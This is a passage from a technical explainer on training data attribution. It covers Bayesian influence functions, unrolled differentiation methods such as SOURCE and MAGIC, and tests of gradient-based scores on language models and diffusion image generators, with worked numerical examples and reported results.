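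In the averaging model with labels 4, 4 and 10, the Hessian is 3, so the sampled values of w have a mean of 6 and a variance of 1/3. At w = 6, the loss on the example labelled 10 has slope 6 − 10 = −4. Its covariance with w is therefore −4 × 1/3 = −4/3. The influence is the negative of this covariance, +4/3, which matches the ordinary influence function. For a network, a penalty keeps the samples near the trained parameters, and its strength acts as damping. The damped influence function is then the leading term of the covariance estimate, which also includes effects of higher-order curvature.

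So far this has changed accuracy only modestly. With ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Bayesian influence functions matched EK-FAC within the margin of error on larger datasets and did slightly better on smaller ones. Both beat TRAK and plain gradient dot products. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this network of two million parameters. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian scores predicted the results of retraining less well than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. They didn't test ASTRA, which improved on EK-FAC by a wide margin for the same type of network.

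Sampling's advantages over EK-FAC are its speed and its support for any layer, not just linear and convolutional ones. On the largest language models tested, it was about 100 times faster for 400 training sequences and 18 test prompts. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain those models, so the accuracy of sampling's scores at that size is unknown.

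## Differentiating through the whole training run

Unrolling follows a small change in one example's weight through every recorded training step to the final model. This includes the change's effects on how the features form, which influence functions leave out, and on later training steps, which path sums treat as fixed. Unrolling doesn't assume that training converged or that the loss has a single minimum, and it can account for the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the order of the examples.

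### One matrix for each later step

Take gradient descent on all the data with learning rate η, and let q be the weight of example i in the loss. Write δ_t for dθ_t/dq, the shift in the parameters at step t per unit of extra weight. It starts at zero, and differentiating one training step gives

δ_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) δ_t − η∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

The last term is the example's own push at this step. The matrix I − ηH_t, where H_t is the Hessian at step t, describes how the step changes a shift that is already there. Applying the rule over all T steps and taking the dot product with the final test gradient gives

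df(x)/dq = −η Σ_t g_T(x) · (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

The example's direct effect on the parameters at each step is multiplied by one matrix for every later step, then by the test gradient. With random batches, the example has a direct effect only at steps whose batch includes it, and H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t.

Two steps of training the two-parameter network illustrate this. As in the path-sum example, there is no penalty, the weights start at a = b = 1, and the learning rate is 0.05. The first step raises both weights by 0.2. Half of that comes from point 1, so its push is (0.1, 0.1). At the second step a = b = 1.2, and the matrix is [[0.64, −0.27], [−0.27, 0.64]]. Multiplying by this matrix shrinks the first push to (0.037, 0.037), and point 1 adds a second push of (0.094, 0.094). The final weights are both 1.308, so the influence on the output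 at x = 1 is 2 × 1.308 × 0.131 = 0.34. Deleting point 1 and repeating the two steps lowers the output by 0.36. The path sum gives point 1 a contribution of 0.45 because it ignores how the first push reduces the residuals at the second step.

The off-diagonal entries link the feature to the readout. Here they are negative, so raising b at one step lowers a at the next. When both weights are 0.1, the entries are +0.445, so strengthening either the feature or the readout makes the other grow faster. Unrolling captures the feature route because it includes these entries at every step.

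Replacing all the matrices with the identity leaves only dot products between training gradients and the final test gradient, which is close to TracIn. The HYDRA method makes this simplification to save computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that an accurate approximation of the Hessian matters for good attribution, at least on the clothing images where it tested HYDRA.

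The matrices matter more in a longer run. Suppose both weights start at 0.1 and training takes very small steps until the slope reaches 1.6.

| Estimated or actual change in output at x = 1 | Delete point 1 | Delete point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the path contribution | −0.85 | −0.75 |
| Damped influence function of the final model | −0.26 | +0.08 |
| Unrolling | −0.62 | −0.67 |
| Retrain for the same time | −0.91 | −1.49 |

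Only unrolling gets both signs right and ranks point 2 above point 1. A small change to the slope when it is 0.1 grows to 1.9 times its original size by the time the slope reaches 1.6, because the feature and the readout strengthen each other.

But unrolling still gives a derivative, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as deleting one of two points. If training continues until the slope is 1.799, unrolling predicts that deleting point 1 changes the output by −0.24 and deleting point 2 changes it by +0.23, while the true changes are −0.35 and −1.24. The prediction for point 2 is nearly right when its weight is reduced by only a tenth, which raises the output by 0.025 compared with a predicted 0.023. Deleting the point completely delays the growth of the feature so much that the output falls.

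Unrolling also needs the parameters at every step. For a model with 100 million parameters, stored at four bytes each, saving them for 10,000 steps takes four terabytes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that, as of 2024, the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had about 300,000 parameters. Some researchers unrolled only the last pass through the data, which misses the effect an example had earlier in training.

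### SOURCE

SOURCE, the method introduced in that paper, divides training into a few segments instead of following each step. It estimates the average effect over random batch orders, from a fixed starting point. Within each segment, it treats the gradients and Hessians as varying randomly around constant averages, which it estimates from saved checkpoints. This reduces the long product of matrices to a simple formula.

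Consider a direction with average curvature σ, and a segment of K steps with learning rate η. An example with an average gradient of 1 in that direction produces a total shift proportional to

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

A later segment multiplies this shift by its own factor of e^(−ηKσ). With η = 0.1 and K = 100, this shrinks the shift much more in a steep direction than in a shallow one.

| Curvature | Shift by the end of the segment | Shift from an influence function | Share left after another such segment |
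|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 90% |

In the steep direction, training has time to converge, so SOURCE agrees with the influence function. In the shallow direction, training has covered only about a tenth of the distance that the influence function assumes. Adding damping of 1/(ηK) to the influence function would have a similar effect, so the damped version is roughly SOURCE with a single segment. As the last column shows, further training on other data erases the shift in steep directions but preserves most of it in shallow ones.

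In the experiments, SOURCE used six checkpoints, usually grouped into three segments, and the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature. This takes six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions, while a variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes three times as much. On models with up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions in every task when each method used a single training run. With ten runs per method, it had the highest LDS in every task except CIFAR-10.

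SOURCE's advantage was clearest where influence functions lack a good justification. On networks that had not converged, after only three passes over partly corrupted data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. Another test trained networks on one set of data and then on another, for example on handwritten digits at four angles and then at a fifth. The methods had to estimate how the first set affected predictions on the second. Influence functions can't separate the two stages, so they treated all the data as one set. In these harder settings, SOURCE with a single run typically beat the other methods with ten. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of deleting a single example.

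Averaging the curvature limits how well SOURCE can capture feature learning. EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature. This keeps the calculation stable, but it also means that later segments can only shrink a push or leave it unchanged. In the two-parameter network, the early growth of the feature comes from negative curvature, so SOURCE could not reproduce the near-doubling of an early push, even with more segments.

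### MAGIC and replay

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative exactly. A derivative of a final output with respect to choices made before training is a metagradient, and when those choices are the example weights, the metagradient is the influence function of the actual training run. An algorithm called REPLAY computes it by going through the run backwards:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the final state of training, which includes the optimiser's running averages as well as the parameters.
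2. Reload the state and the batch from the step before, and compute how the weight of each example in that batch affected the output through this step.
3. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the earlier state, then repeat for the step before that.
4. Add up the effects for each example over all steps.

One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one output. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to score the demonstrations in imitation learning, explains how REPLAY avoids storing every state. REPLAY saves a few checkpoints and reruns training from the nearest earlier one when it needs a state in between. For a run of T steps, this takes on the order of T log T training steps and memory for about log T states.

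In practice, attributing one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, that was about 15 minutes on one A100 processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of outputs, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows.

The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights must change the metagradient only slightly. Many standard procedures aren't smooth. The Adam optimiser, for example, divides by the square root of a running average, and the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero. Adding a small constant inside the root fixes this, but other procedures may take more work to adapt. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training are usually enough to make the rest smooth.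 MAGIC then treats the resulting parameters as a fixed starting point, so it leaves out the examples' effect on the features during those first steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the data and retraining with the same starting parameters and batch order. With 1 percent removed, the LDS was 0.96 for the ResNet-9, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instruction data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On that model, the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes correctly, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were off by at least an order of magnitude. MAGIC's LDS fell as the share of removed data rose towards 20 percent, as expected of a linear estimate.

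Part of the gap comes from the test, which fixes every random choice. The right answer therefore includes the peculiarities of one run, which MAGIC captures and the other methods largely miss. The comparison also left out stronger influence methods such as ASTRA, which came later. Even so, an LDS of 0.96 means a ResNet-9 trained from scratch, whose features form during the run, responds almost linearly to losing 1 percent of its data.

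### Many outputs from a few replays

Attributing 500 outputs one at a time would take 500 replays, or as much computation as at least 1,500 training runs. Chen and colleagues reduce this by replaying combinations of outputs. A replay can start from any weighted sum of the outputs' gradients, and it returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. If three training examples have influences of (1, 0, 2) on one output and (0, 3, −1) on another, replaying the sum of the two outputs returns (1, 3, 1). A single replay is therefore enough for a quantity that is already a sum, such as the total loss on a test set. Getting scores for the individual outputs takes several combinations.

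After each replay, a pass forwards through training measures how strongly each output's scores overlap with that replay's result. The estimate for each output is the part of its scores that the replays so far can reproduce. Chen and colleagues offer two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE minimises the total squared error in the scores, and SPELL is designed to give a high average LDS.

The best choice depends on this aim because some outputs respond to the data far more than others. Across 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the overall size of the scores varied by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the most responsive quarter of the images accounted for 99 percent of the total squared size. With 500 replays, MAGE estimated the large scores almost perfectly but the small ones poorly, so its relative error was 0.0045 over all the scores together but 0.45 for the average image.

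| LDS for 500 outputs, 1% of data removed | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Language model, short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 replays, MAGE | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 50 replays, SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 replays, SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 replays, one per output | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than random combinations, which reached 0.25 and 0.32 with 50 replays. But using a fifth of the replays recovered only about half of the full LDS, and 100 replays still take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs, plus the forward passes. Sketching saves useful computation for someone who has already decided to use metagradients, but it doesn't make them practical for explaining thousands of separate predictions.

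### Full runs and short windows

The language models in these tests were already pretrained, so the runs that MAGIC attributed were short and began with useful features. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic, including problems that multiply and then add. The test was 200 problems that add and then multiply, an order absent from the training data.

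The calculation failed on a model with 86 million parameters. The gradient that REPLAY carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step, or about tenfold every 500 steps. Over 30,518 steps, 45 percent of the scores overflowed, and the largest finite score was about 5 × 10³⁰. Lee and colleagues then capped the size of this gradient and repeated the calculation on an identical run. This time all the scores were finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither distinguishable from chance.

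Each of those values comes from only 12 retrained models, so they are imprecise, though an LDS close to 0.96 would have been obvious. The capped scores are also no longer exact metagradients. The exact ones would probably have been no more useful, because a derivative of 10³⁰ only describes the effect of an extremely small change in the data, and removing a block of text can't change the loss by anything near 10³⁰.

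Attribution worked much better over short windows of training. Lee and colleagues took a model with 152 million parameters at four points in training, continued each for 100 steps on new text, and attributed only those steps. They repeated each window's 100 steps 48 times, each time with a random 1 percent of its text removed. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the one that began as the model was solving its first test problems. The dot product of the training and test gradients at the start of the window takes much less computation, but its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21 on six windows where MAGIC reached 0.57 to 0.99.

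The studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

| Study and model | Starting point | Steps attributed | Examples per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom, ResNet-9 | Random | 600 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-9 | Random | 2,000 | 500 | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues, language model | Pretrained | 256 | 16 | 0.995 |
| Lee and colleagues, 86M language model | Random | 30,518 | 64 | 0.17–0.22 (capped) |
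| Lee and colleagues, 152M language model | Checkpoint | 100 | 512 | 0.86–0.99 |

A random start can't be the whole explanation, since both ResNet-9 models had one. The failed run was 15 times longer than the longest successful one, and tests on the 86-million-parameter model also suggest that length matters. With 256 examples per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. But the LDS was also low, at 0.08, with 64 examples per step, the batch size used in the full run. Because each window used a fixed amount of text, smaller batches meant more steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of length.

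Small batches aren't always a problem either. Chen and colleagues trained their language model on only 16 examples per step, but the peak learning rate was a fortieth of that in Lee and colleagues' windows, so each step changed the model much less.

Smoothness was another obstacle, because the window scores on the smaller model were not finite without a constant inside Adam's square root. A constant of 10⁻⁶ gave an LDS of 0.96, but in a full run with 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned arithmetic. Lee and colleagues found no setting that gave stable scores for the full run and still let the model learn.

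Even a good window score measures only how an example changes existing features over the next 100 steps, because it treats everything the model learned before the window as fixed. It is therefore narrower than a full-run score, and can't be used to predict what the model would be like if it had never seen the example.

The scores are also specific to one run. On the same blocks of text, rankings from windows that differed only in batch size, optimiser or the constant in the square root had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds had correlations between 0.00 and 0.08. The LDS was still high because each ranking correctly predicted its own run, but a single run's scores are almost useless for deciding which individual blocks to include in the next model's training data. Averaging over seeds could help in principle, though correlations this low suggest it would take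 very many runs.

Category-level patterns did carry over. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts were consistently two to three times as common among the most influential blocks as in the text overall, until the model mastered the task.

### Optimiser, learning rate and length of run

Deng and colleagues looked more systematically for the sources of error in unrolling. They tested a simpler target than Lee and colleagues did, the effect of deleting one example from the single step that used it. The standard method for this, SGD-influence, uses the matrices I − ηH_t derived above, which assume plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

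Under AdamW, deleting a gradient also changes the optimiser's running averages of the gradients and of their squares, which affect later steps. AdamW-influence tracks both averages along with the parameters, and needs about three times as much memory and computation as SGD-influence. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
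|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case and roughly doubled the correlation for the language models. When Deng and colleagues instead trained the fully connected network with plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence reached 0.71 and AdamW-influence only 0.05. So AdamW-influence's advantage comes from matching the optimiser used in training, and it isn't a better method in general.

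Nearly all of the remaining error came from treating the change in the parameters as linear. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps move the model further from the point where the linear approximation is exact. It also grows with the number of steps left in the run. For examples used close to the end, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the training set from 512 to 1,024 blocks of text, which also doubled the number of steps, cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. At 10⁻⁵, the correlation fell only from 0.81 to 0.79.

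The correlations at normal learning rates were low even though all these runs were shorter than 100 steps, which is discouraging. The high correlations also warrant some caution. AdamW changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so 78 steps at 10⁻⁵ move a parameter of the digit classifier by less than about 0.001. Its features hardly change, so almost any linear method should do well.

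Deng and colleagues didn't test MAGIC, so their results don't apply to it directly. AdamW-influence approximates the Hessian from products of gradients, and for the larger models it follows only a random subset of the parameters. MAGIC does neither, and it already includes the optimiser's averages. But it makes the same linear approximation, so the learning rate and the length of the run should limit it in the same way. The results from short windows suggest that run length does limit it.

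Deng and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the error in each example's estimated parameter change, using only the original training run. On digit classifiers, the predicted errors had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so a user could identify which scores to distrust without retraining.

One can also select examples during training by estimating how each would affect the validation loss a few steps later. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. On the digits, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. When Llama was fine-tuned on half of the available examples, selecting them this way gave a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.89, compared with 1.96 when they were selected in advance using scores from a complete run.

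### Influence that changes sign

An example can help at one stage of training and hurt at another, as the dog example did in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. Unrolling combines such effects into a single score. In the two-parameter network, point 2 pushes the slope up until it reaches 1.5 and down after that. If training stops at a slope of 1.6, point 2's total influence on the output at x = 1 is +0.67, because the early upward pushes have grown. If it stops at 1.799, the total is −0.23, because by then a push made when the slope was 0.1 has shrunk to about 1 percent of its original size, and the recent downward pushes outweigh the upward ones.

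A score for the whole run can therefore hide a large early effect that later training erased or later pushes cancelled. Splitting the run into windows reveals these effects. In Lee and colleagues' four windows, each text category's average score was small and changed sign between windows. The categories that mattered most also changed. The table shows how common each category was among the 5 percent of blocks that helped most with the test problems, relative to its share of the text.

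| Test problems solved at the start of the window | Worked examples | Single facts | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 17 of 200 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 89 of 200 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 174 of 200 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Worked examples were most prominent before the model could solve any of the problems, and single facts were most prominent while it was learning to solve them. The figures for the most harmful 5 percent of blocks were almost the same, so a category can contain many influential blocks without being helpful on average.

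To measure the overall benefit of each category of arithmetic text, Lee and colleagues deleted all the text in that category and trained on the rest for eight passes, starting from the second window's checkpoint. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without single facts, it solved 126. Worked examples use the same format as the test, which probably explains part of their importance. The worked examples' average score in a 100-step window was close to zero, so adding up the window's scores would not have predicted that the model would fail to learn the skill without them.

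## Tests on large generative models

Differentiating through training and checking scores by repeated retraining are both impractical for a language model trained on trillions of words. Researchers therefore rely on gradient scores that take less computation, and usually check them with few or no retrained models. Many of these checks measure whether high-scoring documents are relevant to the output, for example whether they contain the fact the model stated. But removing a relevant document may not change the output, because the model may also have learned the fact from many others. A document that never states the fact may also have helped the model learn it.

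### Training with and without a chosen property

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested relevance in a setting where they knew which text mattered. They trained one language model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern. If only the first model got a test sentence right, it had probably learned the pattern from the sentences the second model never saw. They then scored 5 million of the first model's training sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

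The models used the GPT-2 design, with up to 356 million parameters, and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This is little text by current standards, but far more than most earlier filtering experiments used. A model passed a test if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one, so guessing would pass 50 percent of the tests. The table shows the percentage passed after training on the full corpus, then after training on the corpus without the chosen pattern.

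| Pattern, with a correct and an incorrect example | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself / herself" | 58.1 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
| Negative polarity: "I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore" | 34.0 → 18.0 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |
| Quantifiers: "There are few / all cars" | 91.7 → 68.5 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
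| Question order: "Which girls ran / ran girls?" | 21.8 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

With enough data, the models learned three of the patterns mainly from the withheld sentences. They still learned the quantifier pattern after filtering, perhaps because it is easy to learn and the filter missed about a fifth of the sentences that had it. The attribution tests used only the sentence pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

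Sindlinger and colleagues compared three scores, all based on compressed gradients from the final model. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the training and test gradients, with no correction for curvature. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, first adjusts the gradients for each layer's approximate curvature. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2025 for tracing facts in large language models, estimates the curvature from products of the compressed gradients. It also gives less weight to directions that are prominent across the test gradients, so that features common to all the test questions don't dominate the scores.

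Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. For example, a sentence about injuries might have an influence of 0.30 on both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and score 0. A sentence with the word "himself" might have influences of 0.20 and 0.05, and score 0.15. The table gives the percentage of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the pattern, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

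| Pattern | Sentence pairs tested | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question order | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on every pattern. In a smaller test, adding the eigenvalue correction raised the average only from 55.9 to 56.1 percent. The amount of training data made only a modest difference, except for reflexives, where precision was much higher for the models trained on less text.

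The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It found sentences with reflexives 100 percent of the time, matched the best gradient score on question order, and did worse on the other two patterns. The perfect score isn't surprising, because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, and Sindlinger and colleagues had identified the reflexive sentences by looking for those same pronouns. The results for question order are also hard to interpret, because in a hand check only 62 percent of the sentences the filter selected had the pattern.

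Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but shows that "boy" goes with a masculine pronoun. Counting only exact matches therefore understates how many high-scoring sentences were useful. But the test was easier than a real investigation, because someone tracing an ordinary output usually has no matching incorrect sentence whose influence they can subtract. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by influence on the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for quantifiers and question order but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity.

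### Finding a fact and predicting its loss

The scores did less well on facts. Here the property was a relation between two entities, such as Paris being the capital of France, and a training sentence counted as a hit if it mentioned both. At most 35 percent of the top ten sentences were hits for the model trained on the general corpus, and at most 26 percent for another model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. For the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities.

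Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", made up 22 percent, which overlap with these. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the step that scales every gradient to the same length. Suppose a long sentence has a gradient component of 2 in the test gradient's direction and 6 in other directions, while a fragment has 1 and 0.5. The long sentence has the larger dot product, 2 against 1. But the cosine divides by the gradient's length, giving 0.32 for the sentence and 0.89 for the fragment. The scaling prevents a few very large gradients from dominating every ranking, but it favours short texts whose gradients have little in other directions.

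Sindlinger and colleagues describe three earlier studies of fact tracing that also found that gradient scores often miss the text that states a fact. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it didn't already know, and BM25 found the relevant examples better than TracIn. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 also beat TrackStar at retrieving text that entails a fact. Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and the 500 highest-scoring documents included one that supported the answer in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

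These are real failures for someone who wants a source to cite or check. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, in *DataDignity*, define the task as ranking the documents that best support a model's response. Their benchmark has 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, so the source of each fact is known. It also includes decoy documents on the same topics, because without them, matching words might be enough to find the source.

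But a document can influence an answer without stating it, as the fact-tracing test in *TRAK* showed. There is similar evidence for grammar. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, William Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns and removed high-scoring sentences that did not contain the pattern. This reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences did. The gradient scores had therefore identified influential sentences that a search for the pattern would miss.

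Conversely, a model often still learns a fact when the text that states it is removed from the training data. Before training the filtered Wikipedia model, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both entities of any fact the full model had learned. They also removed sentences that mentioned just one of them, unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. The full model had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus, and the filtered model still learned 398 of those 659. The filter may have missed some wordings, and a model can sometimes produce the right answer from related facts or from how common each candidate is. Either way, finding a sentence that states a fact is weak evidence that the model would not have learned the fact without it.

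The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the removal of competing answers. For example, a model trained on less text about Warsaw may be less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But each model was trained only once, with its own data order, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance. The attribution test used the 261 facts lost after filtering. If some were lost by chance, there may have been no particular withheld sentences to identify from the scores.

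*Under the Influence* retrained models without sentences chosen by a filter rather than by their gradient scores, so it doesn't settle whether those scores predict the effect of removing sentences. Testing that would require retraining without the highest-scoring sentences and comparing the actual drop with the predicted one.

### Pooling scores by topic and format

If the scores of individual documents are too noisy, averaging them over large groups might still show which kinds of text support an ability. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried this on OLMo3-7B, a language model with a public training corpus. They sorted web documents into 576 groups (24 topics by 24 formats), sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, and used TrackStar to score about 5.7 million documents against four multiple-choice tests. They then averaged the scores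 within each group.

The tests covered social reasoning (SocialIQA), science reasoning (ARC-Challenge), and knowledge of social science and of science and technology (two parts of the MMLU benchmark). Across the 576 groups, average scores for SocialIQA correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other tests, while the other three correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Technical documentation had the highest scores for those three. For SocialIQA, the highest-scoring formats were customer support, FAQs, and question-and-answer forums. Literature was a positive topic for SocialIQA but a negative one for the other tests.

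Averaging the scores of 10,000 documents makes independent errors about 100 times smaller, but it doesn't remove errors that the documents share, such as a bias towards short texts or an error from treating the network as linear. The most extreme group was customer-support text about literature, at 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA. This combination is odd, so it would be worth checking whether something other than social content explains the score.

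A group's total influence also depends on its size, not only on its average score. If a rare kind of text has 10,000 documents with an average score of 1, and a common kind has 100 million with an average of 0.01, their totals are 10,000 and 1 million, so the common kind has far more total influence despite its lower average. In this corpus, the largest group is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. The averages are therefore more useful for deciding which kind of text to add than for estimating the effect of leaving out a whole group.

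Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, checked the scores by unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it forgets certain documents. For each topic, they made one copy of the model forget the documents with the highest scores for a test, and another copy forget random documents on the same topic. They report the median difference in damage between the two copies over 24 topics and three random seeds.

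| Test | Extra loss of accuracy from forgetting high-scoring documents (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores identified documents that mattered for SocialIQA, but forgetting high-scoring documents had little or no effect on the two knowledge tests, and on ARC-Challenge forgetting random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting high-scoring ones. The comparisons were also within topics, so they test whether the scores pick out the right documents on a topic, not whether the map of 576 groups is right.

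Even the positive result is weaker evidence than it seems, because unlearning and gradient scores are closely related. Unlearning moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on the forgotten documents. Like any short stretch of further training, it changes the test loss roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two loss gradients, which is also the basis of the attribution score. Forgetting high-scoring documents should therefore raise the test loss more than forgetting random ones, even if the model would have learned the ability just as well without them. The match isn't exact, because TrackStar rescales the gradients, and Matlin and colleagues took the test gradients from an instruction-tuned version of the model but applied unlearning to the original. Still, three of the four results were weak or reversed, which is discouraging because the check should favour the scores.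 Like an influence function, unlearning also starts from the finished model, so it can't show how the features would have formed without the documents.

### Attribution decay in image generators

A score may also fail to identify an important example because no single example matters much. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied this in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. For a generated image, they worked out what the model would have produced from the same starting noise if one unit of training data had been missing. A unit could be a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. They repeated this for every unit and called the largest change the counterfactual radius. If the radius is small, no single unit was necessary for the image.

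Retraining for every unit would be impractical, so Dai and Gifford built a model that averages the predictions of several components, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove a unit, they switch off every component that trained on it. With four components and two assigned to each unit, there are six possible pairs, enough for six units. Switching off components 1 and 2 removes the unit assigned to that pair, while every other unit still has at least one active component. The number of combinations grows quickly, so 20 components are enough for 184,756 units. The resulting models generated images of roughly the same quality as ordinary diffusion models.

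Dai and Gifford trained 24 such models on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections. The average radius fell as the training set grew, whether they compared images by pixels or by content. They call this decline attribution decay. A model trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest training match was by the painter Robert Campin, and removing all of Campin's work changed the image substantially. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another generated image was by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged.

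The pattern held in several further tests. At a small scale, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, and the radius again fell when the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images. This matters because switching off components in the main experiments also discarded what they had learned from other images, so part of the radius could reflect differences between components. In another test, they divided the digits into 96 groups so that each removal took out about 1 percent of the data, whatever the size of the training set. The radius still fell, so the decay isn't just due to removing a smaller share of the data.

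Similarity became a less reliable guide for the same reason. If a training image is responsible for an output, removing it should change which training image is the closest match. Dai and Gifford estimated the false attribution rate by dividing how often the match stayed the same after this removal by how often it stayed the same after removing a random unit. If these figures were 60 and 80 percent, the rate would be 75 percent. The rate rose with the size of the training set. The closest image may still look very much like the output, but the model would have produced nearly the same output without it.

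These results are limited because only two of the 24 models used artists as units, and the largest training set was thousands of times smaller than those of some commercial generators. Most outputs also changed slightly. Among 3,731 black-and-white digits, only 14 stayed exactly the same whichever unit was missing. Dai and Gifford also note that large generators reproduce a training image almost exactly at a rate of about one in a million, and such an output may well depend on that image.

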